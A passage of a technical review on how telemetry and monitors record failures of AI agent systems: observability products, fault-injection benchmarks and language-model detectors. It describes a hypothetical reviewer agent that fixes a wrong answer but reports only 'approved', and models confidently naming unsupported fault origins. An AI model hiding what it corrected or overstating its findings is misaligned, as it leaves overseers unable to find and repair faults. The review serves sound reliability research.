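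These figures are higher than the Fault Signals Rate partly because the older studies divide by observed failures, and most of the injected bugs caused none. As a share of all injected bugs, logged failures would be 4.6% for Apache, 11.9% for OpenDDS and 12.5% for MySQL, almost the same range as the agents' 4.95% to 13.99%. This doesn't show that people and agents log equally well, because deleting a line of code often has no effect, while killing a database usually does. The older studies also counted log entries that contained nothing specific about the fault. A fair comparison would need the same faults in human-written and AI-generated versions of the same system.

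*ProFIPy* (2020), a fault-injection tool, avoids part of the problem. It can first run the program without faults and drop any bug in code that the workload doesn't reach. It then reports the percentage of experiments in which the software both failed and logged an error.

OpenStack's result was much better, possibly because its components depend on each other, so one can report a failure that began in another. The effects spread across components in 37.5% of the failures, and in 68.3% of those, a component other than the faulty one reported the problem. Such a report leaves a record, but it may lead an engineer to look in the wrong component. Logging was weakest for failures where OpenStack returned no error to the user. OpenStack failed to log a third of these when the bug was in the networking component.

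In 17,387 experiments, Pecchia and Russo (2012), in *Detection of Software Failures through Event Logs*, also found that the same type of failure could be well logged in one system and poorly logged in another. The type of injected bug didn't affect whether the logs reported the failure. In an example from Pecchia's thesis, MySQL logged almost all of its crashes because a separate process detects when the database stops. Apache also has a parent process, but that process does other work as well, and the logs covered only 35% of crashes.

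MySQL and Apache logged hangs much less often, recording 6% and 11% of them. Pecchia examined the code of eight software platforms and found that 73% of their logging calls follow the pattern "if something is wrong, log an error". This pattern misses a fault when the program never reaches the check, as in an infinite loop, or when the check tests the wrong condition. The order service with the wrong clock has no relevant check.

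Pecchia's alternative is to log the start and end of every operation. If the end isn't logged within the usual time, a monitor reports an error, so the program doesn't have to detect its own failure. A hung call would also leave a trace. Cinque, Cotroneo and Pecchia (2013), in *Event Logs for the Analysis of Software Failures*, compared such rules with conventional logging in about 12,500 fault-injection experiments.

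Such rules may suit generated code well because a tool can insert the start and end entries automatically, without relying on a model to predict which failures will matter or to follow an instruction. Ouatiti and colleagues likewise suggest that projects may need automatic checks to get consistent logging from coding agents.

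## Do monitoring products store the failures sent to them?

Even if a program reports a failure correctly, the product that receives its telemetry may drop, delay or misread the report. Carmel Labs' *The State of AI Agent Reliability, Q2 2026* (2026) describes how the company tested seven monitoring, evaluation and security products on a small agent it built to misbehave on request. Carmel Labs sells its own monitoring product, AgentStatus, and argues in the report that existing products leave a gap in the market which AgentStatus is meant to fill, so there is reason to be wary of the report's general conclusions. Its account of two recording failures is more useful because readers can compare it with the vendors' documentation.

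### One agent with five planted failures

Each request to the agent contains a question, such as what the capital of France is, and one of six settings that determine how the agent behaves. The report calls all six settings failure scenarios, but one produces the normal answer, so there are five failures and one control.

| Setting | What the agent does | Where a standard trace would show it |
|---|---|---|
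| normal | Answers "Paris" | – |
| slow | Waits eight seconds, then answers correctly | Duration |
| hallucinate | Answers "Berlin" | Text of the answer only |
| refuse | Declines to answer | Text of the answer only |
| error | Returns HTTP status 500, a server error | Error status |
| drift | Answers an English question in Spanish | Text of the answer only |

OpenTelemetry's rule for errors counts only the server error as a failed operation. The slow answer still has an unusual duration, but the other three failures show only in the text of the answer, so a backend that loses the text has no evidence of them.

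Of the seven products, only Logfire, Langfuse and LangSmith store an agent's traces. Checkly and Datadog Synthetic Monitoring send requests from outside on a schedule and check the replies. The other two are detectors. promptfoo runs a prepared set of test questions, and Lakera Guard screens messages for attacks and harmful content.

Logfire gave the clearest result. All six settings produced a trace within seconds, and the trace of the wrong answer contained the full text about Berlin. That trace also had HTTP status 200 (success), severity level "Info" and no exception. Logfire stored what the agent sent, and the agent's code could not detect that the answer was wrong.

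OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists a standard attribute for recording an evaluator's verdict on an answer, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`, with "correct" and "incorrect" among its example values. Carmel Labs is therefore not quite right when it also says that OpenTelemetry has no attribute for marking an answer as false, although some evaluator has to judge the answer first.

The report gives much less detail about the other four failures. It doesn't include whether any of the three products marked the server error, the easiest case, as an error. Its published results are not enough to calculate a recording rate.

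### A missing header in Langfuse

When Carmel Labs first sent traces to Langfuse, none appeared and Langfuse returned no error. According to the report, the cause was a missing header, a line of information sent with each request. After the testers added `x-langfuse-ingestion-version: 4`, all six settings appeared within seconds. The report concludes that Langfuse silently drops spans without this header.

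Langfuse's documentation now describes a delay instead. *OpenTelemetry (OTEL) for LLM Observability* gives a delay of up to 10 minutes for data sent directly through OpenTelemetry without the header, while *Legacy APIs, features, and ingestion removed* gives up to 15. Langfuse may have changed its behaviour since May, or the testers may have given up too early. The report doesn't state how long they waited. The repair doesn't show which happened, because new traces would have appeared at once in either case. To find out, the testers would have had to search again later for the first batch.

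In seeded-test terms, the verdict could have been "late" rather than "absent". A tester who made the last search after ten minutes, as in the earlier timeout example, might still record a late failure as absent, so the final search should come after the longest delay the vendor documents. Late records can also prevent alerts, because a rule that checks only the last five minutes of data would miss a span that took ten minutes to appear.

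The header also doesn't completely fix older code. It selects the new route into the product, but Langfuse warns that it doesn't make older or incomplete span formats ready for that route. The company plans to remove its legacy ingestion on 16 November 2026, and programs that still depend on it will then stop delivering traces, even if they passed a seeded test before that date.

### Runs without text in LangSmith

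In LangSmith, a product of the company LangChain, each stored span is called a run. The dashboard showed the expected runs in the expected order, but the input and output columns were empty. The testers then queried LangSmith's programming interface directly, which returned 188 runs. In every run, the inputs, outputs and messages were null, and the counts of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) were zero.

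A span can arrive without its content because the two parts follow different rules. This is a simplified version of the span for the wrong answer:

```
name:      agent.llm.call
parent:    agent.request
start:     10:15:02.100
end:       10:15:02.900
status:    unset
attributes:
  gen_ai.request.model = "gpt-4o-mini"
  gen_ai.response.text = "The capital of France is Berlin."
```

Every OpenTelemetry backend can find the first five lines, and needs nothing else to draw the tree of steps. The attributes are a list of names and values to which a programmer can add anything. A backend fills its "output" column by searching this list for names it recognises. If the text is under a different name, the column stays empty even though the backend received the text. Langfuse, for example, puts attributes it doesn't recognise into a general metadata field, where users can't filter by them. The Carmel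 Labs report doesn't mention a search of LangSmith's metadata, so the missing text might have been there.

Two sets of names are in wide use. One comes from OpenTelemetry, and the other, OpenInference, comes from Arize, which makes the monitoring product Phoenix.

| Information | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the model | `gen_ai.input.messages` | `input.value` or `llm.input_messages` |
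| The model's answer | `gen_ai.output.messages` | `output.value` or `llm.output_messages` |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model` | `llm.model_name` |
| Tokens in the input | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `llm.token_count.prompt` |
| Tokens in the output | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | `llm.token_count.completion` |

A team can also lose the text by forwarding only its spans. OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows that instrumentation can put the messages on a separate event instead of the span.

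### The finding that Carmel Labs almost published

The testers nearly reported that LangSmith accepts traces but drops the content of the responses. First, though, they changed the agent to send the OpenInference names alongside the `gen_ai` ones, redeployed it and repeated the six settings. The new runs had inputs and outputs, including the answer about Berlin. Only the names had changed, so LangSmith was evidently able to store the text.

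Changing the agent exposed the mistake. The report instead credits the practice of querying each product's interface, but the interface had matched the dashboard, and both supported the false finding. The clean control was also empty, which showed that LangSmith wasn't singling out failures to discard but didn't identify the cause.

A positive control, a record that ought to be stored if the product works, would have been quicker. Carmel Labs used one for Lakera Guard. It sent two known attacks, and Lakera Guard blocked both, so a faulty connection can't explain why none of its 15 detectors reacted to the wrong answer. For LangSmith, the vendor's sample code could have been the control. If the sample's text had appeared in LangSmith and the agent's had not, the testers would have known to compare the attribute names.

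The published finding that LangSmith doesn't read content from `gen_ai` attributes at all is probably still too broad. LangChain's *Trace with OpenTelemetry* now lists dozens of `gen_ai` attributes that LangSmith reads. A copy of the guide from November 2025, before the test, already included several, among them `gen_ai.completion.0.content` for the answer. The test agent put its answer in `gen_ai.response.text`, a name that appears in neither version of the guide nor in OpenTelemetry's own list. The simplest explanation of the missing answer is that the agent used a name outside the standard.

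The token counts may have a different explanation. The report gives the official name for input tokens, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, but the November 2025 guide listed only the older `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`. If LangSmith still supported only the older name in May, the agent was right and LangSmith was out of date.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. Adding the OpenInference names showed that they work, but not that every `gen_ai` name fails. A run with `gen_ai.completion.0.content` and no OpenInference names would have tested that directly.

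### Whose fault is a missing record?

In both cases the telemetry was missing or incomplete because of the testers' setup, so the first results were misleading as evidence about the products. Before claiming that a product loses failures, a tester has to configure it according to its documentation, and should run a positive control to show that the setup works.

A team testing its own pipeline needs to know whether that pipeline records a failure, not just whether the product can store it. Suppose the returns assistant's production code sends its answers under a name that LangSmith doesn't recognise. An investigator who opens LangSmith will find an empty output column. The correct verdict for that pipeline is "incomplete", even though the fault isn't in the backend. The settings have to match production throughout the test, because correcting a header before recording the result would hide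 the loss the test is meant to detect.

A wrong name is easy to overlook in normal use because the dashboard lists every run, the durations are plausible and no error appears. With the text missing, the wrong answer, the refusal and the Spanish reply look the same as the normal answer. An operator might not notice the problem until someone complained about an answer and an engineer opened the run to read it.

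### What the documentation lists now

The names that a product recognises change over time. For the model's answer, the vendors' pages list the following:

| Attribute holding the answer | LangSmith, November 2025 | LangSmith now | Langfuse now |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.output.messages` (OpenTelemetry, current) | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| `gen_ai.completion` (OpenTelemetry, deprecated) | In a numbered form | Listed | Listed |
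| `output.value` (OpenInference) | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| `gen_ai.response.text` (the test agent) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

A product may read more names than its documentation mentions. Langfuse says it aims to comply with OpenTelemetry's conventions, so it may well handle `gen_ai.output.messages`. Carmel Labs also saw the agent's answer in Langfuse, although the table doesn't confirm either of the agent's two possible `gen_ai` routes. The report doesn't state whether the agent was already sending both sets of names when the testers tried Langfuse, so the text could have come from `output.value`.

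Phoenix also changed on 15 May 2026, when it began converting `gen_ai` attributes to OpenInference on arrival, according to Arize's *OTel GenAI Semantic Convention Auto-Conversion* (2026). If a span has both, the OpenInference values take precedence. The announcement gives one of the converted names as `gen_ai.output.message`, but OpenTelemetry's list has `gen_ai.output.messages`. This is probably a typo, which a quick test with a planted answer could confirm.

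Other tools use their own names. According to *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support* (zxzinn, December 2025), Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications stored answers under `ai.response.text`. *Attribute conventions*, the documentation of a tracing plug-in, uses `gen_ai.content.completion`. Splunk, a monitoring company, supplies a translator for spans from LangSmith's own library. According to Splunk's *Translate and collect data from AI applications instrumented with third-party libraries*, these spans use names such as `gen_ai.prompt` and `gen_ai.completion`.

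According to Sentry's *AI agent observability*, any platform that follows the `gen_ai` standard can ingest the resulting spans. Even if so, some products may not show the spans' content. Sentry's own sample queries add up `gen_ai.usage.total_tokens`, which is not part of the current conventions, according to LangChain's guide.

A team can reduce the risk by sending both sets of names, as Carmel Labs eventually did. This takes more storage, and a redaction rule that removes personal data from `gen_ai.output.messages` has to cover `output.value` too.

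### Spans that vanish after a successful reply

LangChain's guide also describes a type of data loss that Carmel Labs didn't test. When LangSmith receives a batch of spans, it replies with status 200 before processing them. It then holds any span whose parent hasn't arrived. If the parent doesn't arrive in time, the span expires without appearing as a run, and LangSmith sends no error. Customers who host LangSmith themselves can set the time limit, which is 12 hours by default.

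This could easily affect the returns assistant. Suppose the tool server sends its spans to LangSmith, but another team owns the agent and sends the agent's spans elsewhere. The tool server's record of the database timeout has the agent's span as its parent, so the record never appears in LangSmith. The tool server still receives a 200 response, and its counts of failed exports stay at zero. A team can test for this by triggering a fault in the tool server while the agent's export is switched off, then looking for the tool server's span.

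Langfuse rewrites incomplete spans instead of rejecting them. If the start or end time is missing, it copies the other one, which gives the step a duration of zero. A ten-second timeout would then appear to take no time, removing the best evidence of what went wrong. This mainly affects teams that write their own telemetry code, because OpenTelemetry's libraries export only finished spans.

LangSmith fills a run's error field from the first exception on the span. If an agent retries a search three times within one span and the last attempt fails for a different reason, the field shows only the first reason.

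### Checks that keep the text only when they fail

Datadog Synthetic Monitoring sends a request from outside and checks the reply. It doesn't receive the agent's spans. Carmel Labs set it to check that the reply contained "Paris". When the testers switched the agent to the wrong answer, the check failed from all 28 locations. When they changed the check to look for "Berlin", it passed from all 28, although the agent was still giving the wrong answer. Such a check should behave this way, and its result depends entirely on the text someone chose.

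According to Carmel Labs, Datadog keeps the body of a reply only when a check fails. A wrong answer that satisfies the check is therefore recorded as a pass, without its text. For example, "Berlin replaced Paris as the capital of France" would pass a check for the word "Paris". If someone discovered the error a week later, they couldn't tell from Datadog's results what the agent had said or when it started saying it.

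Like tail sampling, keeping only failed replies saves storage but preserves evidence only of the failures that the check already detects. A team that uses outside checks should therefore make sure that the reply text also reaches its traces, and plant at least one wrong answer that will pass the check.

### How reliable is the Carmel Labs report?

Several details in the report are wrong or inconsistent. It says Checkly's default check sends a GET request, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and expects status 200. The agent accepts only POST requests, which carry data, and answered with status 405, "method not allowed". The report says the check was passing, but a check that expects 200 should fail on a 405, so at least one part of that account must be wrong. The report also claims that a check for "Paris" would fail on the answer "Paris, France", which contains the word.

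The testers report 188 runs in LangSmith and about 188 results in Datadog. The match could have an innocent explanation, such as LangSmith recording the requests that Datadog sent. But the Datadog figure also seems low for a check that the testers say they ran from 28 locations every five minutes for a few hours. If every location ran each time, the check would produce 336 results per hour and reach 188 in about half an hour.

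The report wrongly attributes the `gen_ai` names to a draft by the W3C, the body that sets standards for the web. They belong to OpenTelemetry, a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The error doesn't affect the results, but it suggests that the testers didn't know the naming scheme well enough for the conclusion they drew about it.

The summary also overstates the gap in the market. According to the summary, only promptfoo correctly identified the wrong answer as a failure. But the same report earlier describes a Langfuse evaluator, a second model that checked whether the stored answer was factually correct and rightly marked it wrong. One of promptfoo's checks for that setting, that the answer must not contain "Berlin", also made the failure easier to detect.

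Carmel Labs offers the agent's source code and the data for each product only on request. Nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment. AIMultiple tried 15 observability platforms and measured how much four of them slowed down a travel-planning system over 100 identical queries, which doesn't test whether they stored its failures.

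## If a fault is in the trace, can a reader tell?

A delivered record can contain every detail of a fault and still look normal, as Logfire's trace of the answer "Berlin" did. Recognising the fault then depends on what the reader already knows.

Suppose a marketing employee asks the returns assistant for the prices in a contract that only the purchasing department may see. A guardrail should block the request, but a bug makes it approve everything. In the same run, a supplier search times out. The two steps might leave these invented records:

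```
execute_tool supplier_search   status=error   error.type=timeout   duration=10.06s
guardrail contract_access      status=unset   decision=pass        duration=0.04s
```

Anyone can tell from the first line that a step failed, even without knowing what the assistant is for. The second line looks exactly like the record of a legitimate approval. A reader needs to know the access policy, the employee's department and the type of contract to recognise that it records a failure.

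*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment with tool-using agents, similarly separates failures that an agent can read from those it must infer. In its quiet fault, the tool call succeeds but returns a wrong value of the right type, such as a number that is off by 20% to 60%. Someone who reads the trace later must also infer the failure.

A detector can miss a recorded fault because it lacks information or because it uses the information poorly, and these problems need different repairs. If a faulty run and a clean run produce identical records, no detector can tell them apart from the records alone, so the team has to record more or give the detector outside knowledge such as the policy. If one detector reliably finds the fault in a record and another misses it, the second detector is weak.

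### Ten faults in five agent systems

AgentChaosBench, the collection of faulty traces mentioned earlier, tests how well language models diagnose faults from telemetry. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*When Agentic Executions Fail*, 2026) built it from five applications: a database assistant, a book writer, a social media manager, a web page generator and a recruitment assistant. In each, three to five agents pass work to each other over the Agent-to-Agent protocol and call tools through MCP. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a local model, and Langfuse collected the traces.

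The researchers put injectors at the boundaries between an agent and its tools, its model, its guardrails and the other agents. They gave each application five inputs and ran each input once without a fault and once with each of ten faults, producing 25 clean and 250 faulty traces. When a fault fired, the injector wrote the fault's type and location to a separate file. The researchers then removed all injection marks from the traces.

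Five language models read the traces one at a time and ranked the likely fault types, with "no fault" as an option. Four were local models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the fifth was DeepSeek-v4-pro, a frontier model. Half of the full traces were longer than about 108,000 tokens, too long for three of the local models. The main test therefore used a compact version with one line per span, showing the span's name, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview of the output.

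The last two columns count the cases, out of 25, in which the right fault type was among the model's first three answers.

| Injected fault | Evidence in the trace | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Error status | 25 | 24 |
| Call to another agent times out | Timeout error | 20 | 23 |
| Tool's reply delayed by 15 seconds | Longer tool span | 9 | 11 |
| Another agent's reply delayed by 15 seconds | Longer span, mixed with normal variation | 13 | 7 |
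| Agent repeats a tool call | Three or more identical calls | 6 | 2 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | A different tool from the clean run | 5 | 3 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | A different agent from the clean run | 3 | 10 |
| Oversized reply fills the model's context | Output over 1.3 times the clean size | 1 | 0 |
| Tool's reply altered | Different output from the clean run | 5 | 4 |
| Guardrail approves a forbidden request | The decision "pass" | 1 | 1 |

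When only the first answer counted, the local models identified the right fault type in 13.6% to 19.2% of faulty cases and DeepSeek-v4-pro in 24.8%. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. DeepSeek-v4-pro identified the responsible component in 31% of the cases that had one, and both the type and the component in 22%. The local models got both right in 8% to 16%.

DeepSeek-v4-pro's 85 successes in the table include 47 on the two fault types with an explicit error. For the other eight types it succeeded in 38 of 200 cases, or 19%, which is below the 27% expected from three random guesses. One likely reason is that the model is cautious about reporting faults. It correctly recognised 22 of the 25 clean traces, and Qwen3-14B recognised 24, but a model that rarely raises a false alarm may also answer "no fault" when a fault occurs without an explicit error. Zhang and colleagues report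 that "no fault" was the usual answer for the bypassed guardrail.

A weak detector can miss a fault that the trace records, as happened with the repeated tool call. DeepSeek-v4-pro put this fault among its first three answers only twice, even though the compact trace printed the number of identical calls on the relevant line. A short script that flags any tool called three times with the same input might have done much better, although it would also flag legitimate repetition. The researchers left rule-based detectors to future work.

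For the bypassed guardrail, the missing policy is a more likely cause. The altered reply is harder to classify, because the compact trace held only a preview of each output, which may have ended before the altered part. DeepSeek-v4-pro did no better overall with the full traces (21.6%), but the paper doesn't break that result down by fault.

An engineer who used such a model would also get inconsistent advice. When the researchers reran DeepSeek-v4-pro on the same traces, its first answer differed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

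### Why these scores are not recording rates

Every faulty trace in AgentChaosBench was supposed to contain evidence of its fault, because it would be unfair to penalize a detector for missing a fault that the trace doesn't show. An automatic audit compared each faulty trace with the clean trace for the same input and looked for the expected signal. If the signal was missing, the researchers found the problem in the injection code and revised the code until the signal appeared.

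This is sensible for a test of diagnosis, but it removes the cases that a recording test is meant to find. The paper doesn't report how many cases needed repair, or whether any fault had taken effect without leaving a signal. AgentChaosBench therefore can't show how often a pipeline fails to record a fault.

A team that wants to know how many faults its detector would catch needs both measurements:

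$$\text{share caught} = \text{share recorded} \times \text{share of recorded faults recognised}$$

If the pipeline records 88% of faults and the detector recognises half of those, the detector catches 44% of all faults. AgentChaosBench can help estimate only the share of recorded faults that the detector recognises.

The audit also had an advantage over the detectors because it was given the signal to look for. Its success shows the evidence was present, but not that someone who didn't know the fault type could have found it among a hundred spans.

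### What a matching clean trace improved

In another experiment, the models also received the clean trace for the same input. They then included the right fault type in their first three answers more often, by 3.9 percentage points for the smallest local model and 10.7 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers left out one local model, Qwen3.5-9B, because it hit its output limit on more than half of the paired cases.

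The clean trace helped most when the fault was an abnormal size or duration. For Qwen3-14B, the rate rose by 55 points for oversized replies and by 35 points for slow tools. An output of 12,000 characters might be normal for a book chapter, so a reader needs to know how long the chapter usually is.

Results for altered replies got worse by 5 to 15 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that the text of a plausible wrong output doesn't differ from that of a correct one in any consistent way that a model could interpret as corruption. If one trace has "thirty days" and the other "fourteen", a reader can see the replies differ but still has to decide whether the difference is a fault or a legitimate update.

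The clean trace didn't help with the guardrail fault either. According to the paper, this is because the guardrail also records "pass" for a harmless request in the clean run. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of the fault, in which the guardrail approves a request it should block. A working guardrail would have blocked a forbidden request in the clean run, so the two traces would have differed. If the request was harmless, forcing a "pass" changed nothing, and there was no failure to recognise. The guardrail scores are therefore uncertain evidence, although a reader without the policy would still have trouble telling from a single trace whether the guardrail had failed.

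Production teams seldom have a clean run of the same request. They may have thousands of similar runs, from which they can work out typical durations and sizes. But even many past approvals can't show whether the policy allowed this one.

### A delay hidden by normal variation

AgentChaosBench added the same delay of about 15 seconds to tool calls and to calls to another agent. Tool calls are normally short, and the affected spans were 15.0 seconds longer at the median than in the clean run. For calls to another agent, the difference ranged from −3 to +26 seconds across the applications.

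The calling agent's span covers the delay and all the work that the other agent does. If $W$ is the time spent on that work, then

$$\text{measured difference} = 15 + (W_{\text{faulty}} - W_{\text{clean}})$$

A difference of −3 seconds means the other agent happened to work 18 seconds faster in the faulty run, which more than offset the 15-second delay. A difference of +26 seconds means it took 11 seconds longer. The timings varied this much even though the inputs were the same and the model's settings removed deliberate randomness, so they would probably vary even more in production.

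The telemetry recorded the total duration correctly, but the total alone doesn't show the delay. Comparing spans in the trace may still reveal it. Suppose the caller's span lasts 52 seconds and the receiving agent's span lasts 36. An alert rule that compared the 52 seconds with a usual 55 would not fire, but subtracting one span from the other shows that 16 seconds passed somewhere between the two agents. This subtraction works only if both agents record spans and the delay falls outside the receiving agent's span. A team can check this by planting a delay.

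All four local models named this fault among their first three answers more often than the tool delay, even though the tool delay left a much clearer signal. They may have tended to attribute any slow run to communication between agents. The paper doesn't report how often they named this fault in other traces, so readers can't check this.

### Which fields lead back to the origin

Even if a reader can tell that a run failed, the trace may not show where the failure began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a trace a reader needs to find that point, by giving language models traces of the same faulty runs with different fields removed.

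In their main fault, one step picks a valid reference to the wrong record, and the mistake takes effect several steps later. For example, the returns assistant's planning step might choose the label "Quillmark-old" instead of "Quillmark-current". A later step looks up the label, another edits the old contract without raising an error, and the failure appears only when a final check finds that the wrong contract has changed.

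The benchmark has 216 faulty traces and 96 clean ones. The ranges below cover five models: Claude Opus 5, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5.

| What the models could read | Detecting a failure (F1) | Naming the step where it began |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Generic OpenTelemetry or OpenInference fields | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| All text content replaced by a placeholder | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
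| Only step order, type, status and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

Detection was easy because every faulty run ended with a failed check. The detection scores near 100% don't apply to silent failures, which have no such check. With the generic fields, about 99% of the models' answers named the step where the wrong update became visible, so an engineer who trusted those answers would start the investigation in the wrong place.

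Zhu and Pu used the same conservative selection of fields for both standards, and that selection left out the content of decisions. A team can record that content in an optional or custom field, so the row for generic fields doesn't show that OpenTelemetry can't carry the missing evidence.

Zhu and Pu sorted the fields into seven groups and removed one group at a time to find out which information mattered. When they removed the decision content, which here was the chosen label, no model found the origin in any of 144 faulty traces. The benchmark contains pairs of traces that differ only in which step made the wrong choice. Removing the decision content made the two traces in each pair identical, so no reader could have named the origin correctly in both.

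Even with identical pairs, a guesser would be right half the time. The models scored zero because 98.1% of their answers named the later step that looked up the label. So they lacked the necessary evidence, but they also tended to pick the first visible sign of trouble.

From the same full traces, Qwen 3.7 Max found the fault's origin in 33.8% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found it in 97.2%. Using a stronger model helped, but so did giving Qwen 3.7 Max less information. In the test on 144 faults, it scored 40.3% with all seven groups, but every model scored at least 86.1% with only four of them: the identity of each step, the decisions, the table linking labels to records, and the final check's evidence. The extra detail about tool results and status had probably led Qwen 3.7 Max to choose later steps.

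Zhu and Pu also tested whether models would answer "insufficient evidence", as the instructions allowed, when a trace doesn't identify a single origin. On the more detailed of the identical pairs, Claude Opus 5 named one origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so in every case. An instruction to rule out other origins first reduced the rate for the first three models but had no effect on the other two. A model's confident diagnosis is so often unsupported that it is poor evidence that the trace contained the answer.

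High scores for finding the failing step can also come from a shortcut. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that, on the datasets it examined, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the run. Zhu and Pu checked similar rules, such as always naming the failed final check, and each scored 0%, so the best models must have used the content of the traces.

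The benchmark's main weakness is that its faults are artificial and follow one pattern. The same five models were also tested on 218 traces of failures from three public agent systems. They identified the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases with the full trace, and in none when the content was hidden. Content matters there too, but 97% accuracy is unlikely on ordinary failures.

### One hundred errors that left the telemetry unchanged

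An existing defect can hide a planted fault. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested an early-stage system that audits company documents such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. They invented 120 companies and prepared a clean set of documents for each. For 100 of the companies, they also prepared a set with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier name. This made 220 runs in total.

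These errors were in the documents the system had to check, so they weren't runtime faults like a timeout. A working system would have reported them as audit findings, but this one approved every document. It had two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents with each other received nothing to compare.

The researchers' monitors applied fixed rules and statistics to the telemetry, including how many fields the system had extracted and how long each stage took. They raised 10,453 findings, 10,057 of which came from one monitor that responded to the misread documents. According to the paper, runs with and without a planted error produced indistinguishable patterns of findings. The paper doesn't give separate counts for the two groups, so readers can't judge how closely they matched.

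This result mainly reflects missing information. The system never compared an invoice with its purchase order, so the telemetry contained no mismatch for a monitor to find. Stricter thresholds on the same measurements wouldn't have helped. The errors were still in the documents, and the researchers' checking programs had confirmed every one before the test. A detector that read the documents might have caught some, but the study didn't include one based on a language model.

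Boston and colleagues limit the conclusion to defects that behave the same way on every document. If the system had misread only long documents, errors in short ones might still have shown up. They recommend repairing these uniform defects before trying to detect individual errors, which seems right. The returns assistant would have the same problem if its search tool returned an empty list for every supplier, because a contract with a wrong return period would then leave the same trace as a correct one.

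One monitor in the study falsely reported missing documents in all 220 runs because hidden files created by macOS had doubled the expected number. These reports made up 220 of the 243 findings that the system passed to people for investigation.

### Truncated replies

AgentChaos, from a different team than AgentChaosBench, plants faults in the replies that agents receive from their language model. According to the tool's documentation, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, the researchers check the traces after each run and leave out tasks in which the fault never fired. They measure harm as the drop in the share of tasks solved at the first attempt.

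Truncated replies did the most harm, yet the researchers' methods diagnosed them correctly in only 4.3% of cases. Across all faults, rule-based diagnosis was right about 52% of the time and diagnosis by a language model about 47%. According to the project page, truncation differs from other faults because agents detect server errors and timeouts and try again, but treat a shortened reply as valid and pass it on. The page doesn't include the size of the drop for truncation alone or specify which method the 4.3% refers to.

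The low figure could have either cause. Language-model services normally include a field for the reason a reply ended, set to "length" if the reply reached the size limit. AgentChaos has a separate fault that shortens the reply and sets this field, so its ordinary truncation fault presumably leaves the field unchanged, and the most direct evidence would be missing. A careful reader might still notice a sentence that stops halfway or a bracket that never closes, so the detector would be partly responsible for the low figure. But the tool's diagnosis function works from the agent's output, where the shortened reply may no longer appear. If the experiments used the same input, even a careful reader could have missed the fault.

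A team can make this fault easier to recognise by storing the length of each reply with the token count the service reports. If the service counted 400 output tokens and the stored text contains about 120, part of the reply was probably lost before it was stored.

### Improving the detector

Changing a detector's instructions can make a large difference. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a language model that judged only the outcome of each run flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones. It also flagged 33% of clean runs, so many of its correct alarms were probably accidental. With the correction for accidental matches from the earlier section, it really detected only about 18% of the silent faults:

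$$\frac{0.451 - 0.330}{1 - 0.330} \approx 0.18$$

When told to check every step, the same model flagged 77% of the silent faults and none of 100 clean runs, so most of the silent faults were recognisable from the steps.

One hundred clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. *trajectory-judge* calculates that at that rate, if 5% of production runs contained a fault, only 55% of alarms would be correct. For the judge that looked only at outcomes, 9% of alarms would be correct, or about ten false alarms for every real one.

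Rules and language models also tend to miss different faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted 416 faults in the records of medical agents. A rule-based checker found 71% of them, a majority vote of language models found 87%, and the two together found 97%. The benchmark's grader found 91% but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A skipped step creates no error message, so a detector needs information about which steps were required.

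Unused evidence is also common in failures that nobody planted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 published failures of multi-agent systems and found that, in most of them, the record of the run already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure. It used AI tools to annotate the runs, so the exact count is less certain than the activation records in a seeded test.

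When a detector misses a seeded fault, the team can give the same record to an engineer who doesn't know what the fault was. If the engineer finds it, the detector needs improving. If not, the team can give the engineer the policy, then a clean trace, and see which one makes the fault recognisable. If neither does, the instrumentation has to record more.

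## Do an agent system's own checks report the faults they notice?

Suppose a second agent, the reviewer, checks each of the returns assistant's draft answers against the supplier's contract before the employee sees it. The search tool wrongly returns "thirty days", and the draft repeats it. The reviewer finds "fourteen" in the contract, corrects the answer and outputs only "approved". The employee gets the right answer, but the trace shows a successful search followed by an approval. The search tool may well return the same wrong value again, and nothing in the stored records would lead anyone to repair it.

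Here a model noticed the fault and dealt with it. The record is missing because nobody asked the model to write one.

*Sabot* (July 2026), a solo project by Jeff Otterson (Jott2121 on GitHub), tested how often agent systems flag planted faults. Otterson published the specification before the runs that counted, added his predictions before the second experiment, and released the traces of all 2,025 runs. He also publishes his own tools for checking AI agents' work, so he may have an interest in showing that existing checks fall short, but anyone can recompute his main scores from the traces.

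### Nine hundred planted faults

Otterson planted 900 faults in LLM agent systems built with three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. He ran each framework in a default and a "guardrail" configuration. The published counts imply five tasks, six fault types and five repetitions of every combination. One fault type alters a value in a tool's reply, and another silently replaces the model with a weaker one.

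Each fault receives three separate verdicts:

- detected, if a component of the agent system flagged the fault
- reacted, if the system acted on the flag
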